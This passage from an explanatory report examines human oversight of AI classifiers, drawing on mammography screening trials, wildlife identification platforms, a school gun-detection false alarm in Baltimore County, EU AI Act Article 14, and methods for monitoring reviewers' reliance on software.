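| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Science Media Centre Spain's summary for journalists, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast screening* (2026), reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish any reduction. The trial was designed to show that the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers,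 and it did.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, judging by the rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because random assignment should have made the number of cancers in each group nearly equal, most of the difference must be due to chance, cancers that would be found in the standard group at a later screening, or cancers that would never have caused harm. These extra detections also raise the measured sensitivity, which counts only cancers diagnosed during follow-up. The findings of Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because the additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones and the AI group did not have more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

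MASAI provides strong evidence about the arrangement as a whole but very little about any radiologist's trust. The women's outcomes depended on the software, the sorting, the hidden marks and the recall instruction, and the trial did not vary these separately. The published results do not include how often radiologists changed their minds after turning on the marks, or whether they were right to. Some radiologists may have skimmed every examination with a low score, but if so, the gains elsewhere outweighed what they missed.

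A hospital that wants these results should therefore copy the procedure as well as buy the software. Even then it may not get them, because the study was limited to 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years of screening experience, and to mammograms from one make of machine at four sites in southwest Sweden.

### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

In PRAIM, which was less controlled and closer to ordinary work, 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to open it in the AI viewer. Both readers used the viewer for only 107,769 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. For the rest, one reader did not see the viewer's alerts, so there was often still an independent reader, though no one had planned it.

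Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. These figures are statistically adjusted because some radiologists unexpectedly used the AI viewer to read examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched partly because their usual software could zoom all four images at once and made it easier to show annotations to colleagues. This left more cancers in the group without AI, which would have made an unadjusted comparison misleading. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the software's prediction and the pair of readers, and several checks supported their result, but random assignment would have been more reliable.

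PRAIM's records, unlike MASAI's, show each time a radiologist changed their mind after an alert, because alerts appeared only after a first reading. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts (48%), so they were clearly not following the software automatically. It is still unknown whether they were right to reject the other 1,156, because some of those women may turn out to have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

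The habit with the two viewers is a warning to designers. The researchers had planned for people either to rely on the software or not, but the radiologists chose which cases to give it. A missing zoom function influenced adoption more than anyone had expected.

### Oversight by a community

Wildlife projects have checked uncertain identifications for years, mostly with volunteers. eBird uses filters that list which species and how many birds are plausible for each place and date, and it sends any record outside those limits to a volunteer expert for the region. The reviewer can look at the photo or recording and write to the birder for details. A record the reviewer does not confirm stays on the birder's own list but out of the public data, so overruling a birder does little harm to them or to science, which loses only one doubtful record.

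But the reviewer sees only records the filter flags as unusual. If Merlin misidentifies a rare bird as a common one, the record passes without review. The arrangement also depends on the reviewer having time, and the Maryland reviewer whose workload has grown so much has less time for each record.

iNaturalist relies on agreement. An observation with a photo, a date and a place can become "Research Grade" once at least two members have identified it and more than two thirds of those who did agree on the species. How much that agreement is worth depends on where the names came from. If two members each misidentify 10% of photos and do so independently, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both accept the same suggestion from a model that is wrong on 10%, they will agree on a wrong name for 10%, and the observation will look equally well confirmed. A second member who clicks "Agree" without looking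 closely adds a vote but no evidence. An obvious remedy is to ask the second person for a name before showing the first name or the model's suggestion.

Camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes, produce far more images than anyone can check. In *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images with deep learning*, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2018) applied a neural network to 3.2 million images from the Serengeti that volunteers had already labelled. If the network labelled only when it was confident, it could label 99.3% of the images and match the volunteers' accuracy of 96.6%, leaving fewer than one image in 100 for people to check.

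The remaining errors are among the confident labels, which nobody checks, and they are unlikely to be spread evenly. A network can do well on average while mislabeling most pictures of a rare species. Ecologists also move cameras, and *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that accuracy can fall sharply at sites missing from the training data. People should therefore also check a random sample of the confident labels, with extra images from rare species and new sites. For a population count, the sample may be enough, because researchers can use it to correct the totals without finding every mistake. A radiologist cannot rely on corrected totals, because each patient needs a correct reading.

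### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police with drawn guns confronted a group of teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after a camera system made by Omnilert flagged one of them, who had been eating crisps, as possibly holding a gun. People had reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. This is the most instructive part of the case, but news reports often leave it out and describe only an AI mistaking a bag of Doritos for a weapon.

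Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

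The company's own monitoring staff had also looked at the image earlier and passed it on, according to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*. These monitors filter out 96% of what the software flags, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. So of every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required police. The others were not all plain mistakes, since some showed replica guns or objects that deserved a second look. Still, the software's 90% probability of a firearm, which the students' lawsuit cites, would have been a very poor guide to whether officers were needed.

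According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone doing this on a phone could easily overlook the separate message that cancelled the alert. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to police, who told her they had already cleared the grounds.

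The principal relied on an alert that she didn't know her colleagues had withdrawn. This is hard to call automation bias, because she looked at the evidence and tried to reach the people responsible, and nothing in these accounts shows that she ignored signs that the object was harmless. The district says it sent principals these alerts "for awareness purposes", and only the central safety office was supposed to validate or cancel them. But it is hard for a principal to see a picture of a possible gun at her own school and not act on it. By sending the alert to 15 people, the district gave more people a chance to notice a real threat, but also to set off a response to a false one.

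The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train staff twice a year and have everyone use the company's app so that they see alerts in the same format. Reviewing the number of recipients and using one format address the cause more directly than training does. A designer could also put the word "cancelled" on the image, or have the link stop working once a reviewer has cleared the alert. The precinct could also check an alert's status with the safety office before sending officers, if this takes only seconds.

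Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* page says the students want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The court has not yet ruled.

Matthews reports that, in a second lawsuit, a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's system was running but did not detect the gun. If that is true, even careful reviewers could not have caught the error, because they see only what the software flags.

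### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

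The law goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies. According to the text on activeMind.legal, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate checks matter here for the same reason as on iNaturalist, because a second person who has seen the first one's verdict may just repeat it. The rule would not cover a gun detector like the one in Baltimore County, which looks for objects.

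None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date should apply to most mammogram classifiers. A bird or mushroom app is probably not legally high-risk, even if it is dangerous to foragers.

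### Doubts about the duty to oversee

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world and raises two objections to them. First, people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, as research on automation bias shows. Second, by promising oversight, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and then blame the person overseeing them. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public would be able to review both.

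Green's first objection is well supported for reviewers who check a long series of mostly correct outputs. It is less convincing against oversight in general, because MASAI and PRAIM both kept people in the process and got good results. They tested deliberately designed arrangements on hundreds of thousands of women, which is close to what Green asks for. The second objection is more political than psychological, and the screening trials don't answer it.

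*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over their own behaviour, and intentions that suit the role. The Baltimore County reviewers had the facts, evidently meant well, and judged correctly within two minutes. But they lacked power over the effects, because cancelling the alert in the software did not stop anyone from acting on it.

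Legal scholars doubt that making people aware of automation bias will achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts the duty to raise awareness mainly on the companies that provide a system, although the bias also depends on the system's design and the context of use. A hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads per hour and whether she sees the software's flags first, and the software company can't change either. The paper also points out that the duty to raise awareness is difficult to enforce. Even when people are aware of the bias, that may not be enough, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a chatbot gave them wrong suggestions.

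*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests do not easily handle a requirement such as effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but to find out whether oversight is effective, she would have to measure how often reviewers correct errors and how often they change right answers to wrong ones ($c$ and $w$ in the worked example). Article 14 does not set a minimum for either.

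### Monitoring reliance in service

A hospital can estimate those quantities itself, and it should keep doing so because they change. Eisemann and colleagues point out that their data come from a period when radiologists were still learning to use the software and may not describe how they will behave later. The software changes too; during PRAIM, the company updated its product ten times and the underlying models three times. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an old and a new version of one mammogram classifier. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Where the score determines how many people read an image, this improvement also changes the radiologists' work.

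Asking users how much they trust the system is the easiest kind of monitoring and the least informative, but it is what researchers usually do. Of the 140 healthcare studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-reports.

**Override rates** are nearly as easy to measure, because the software can log them. But like agreement rates, they don't show whether reviewers overrule the right outputs. A sudden change is still worth investigating. If the rate falls from 4% to 1%, either the software has improved or reviewers have stopped checking its outputs.

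The log is much more useful if it records the person's first answer, the software's answer, the final answer and the eventual diagnosis, because the hospital can then calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance ratios. Workflows in which the person reads first produce this record routinely, but if the software's output appears from the start, there is no first answer to log.

Real errors are rare, so the hospital adds **planted test cases** to the normal workload. These are images with known diagnoses, including some on which the software is wrong. Airport security scanners similarly project pictures of weapons into images of real luggage and then notify the screener that it was a test, so she learns within seconds how she did.

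The planted errors should be ones the software has made, since errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to spot. There should be enough of them to give a usable estimate. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 26% to 55%, and with 80 of 200 it narrows to about 33% to 47%. But planting too many makes the target more common and the reviewers more alert than usual, so a department may have to spread 200 cases over a year or more. It also has to remove every planted case before staff try to contact the patient.

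**Audits by user group** look for differences that an average hides. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors overall, everyone may be catching 40%, or the day staff may be catching 60% and the night staff 20%, which would need a different remedy. Auditors can sensibly divide users by experience, workload or site, and an app company could compare new members with long-standing ones. Auditors should also divide the images, for example by patients' age or breast density, because a reviewer may correct the software well for one group of patients and badly for another.

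Comparing individuals is risky. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening examinations a year will see about 30 women with cancer, and the software will be wrong about only some of them. The radiologist with the worst result may have been unlucky, so a department should check whether a poor result recurs on a second set of cases before acting on it.

Monitoring should also cover what happens after the reviewer decides. During a drill, a school district could send a planted alert, have the safety office cancel it, and check whether anyone still makes a call in response.
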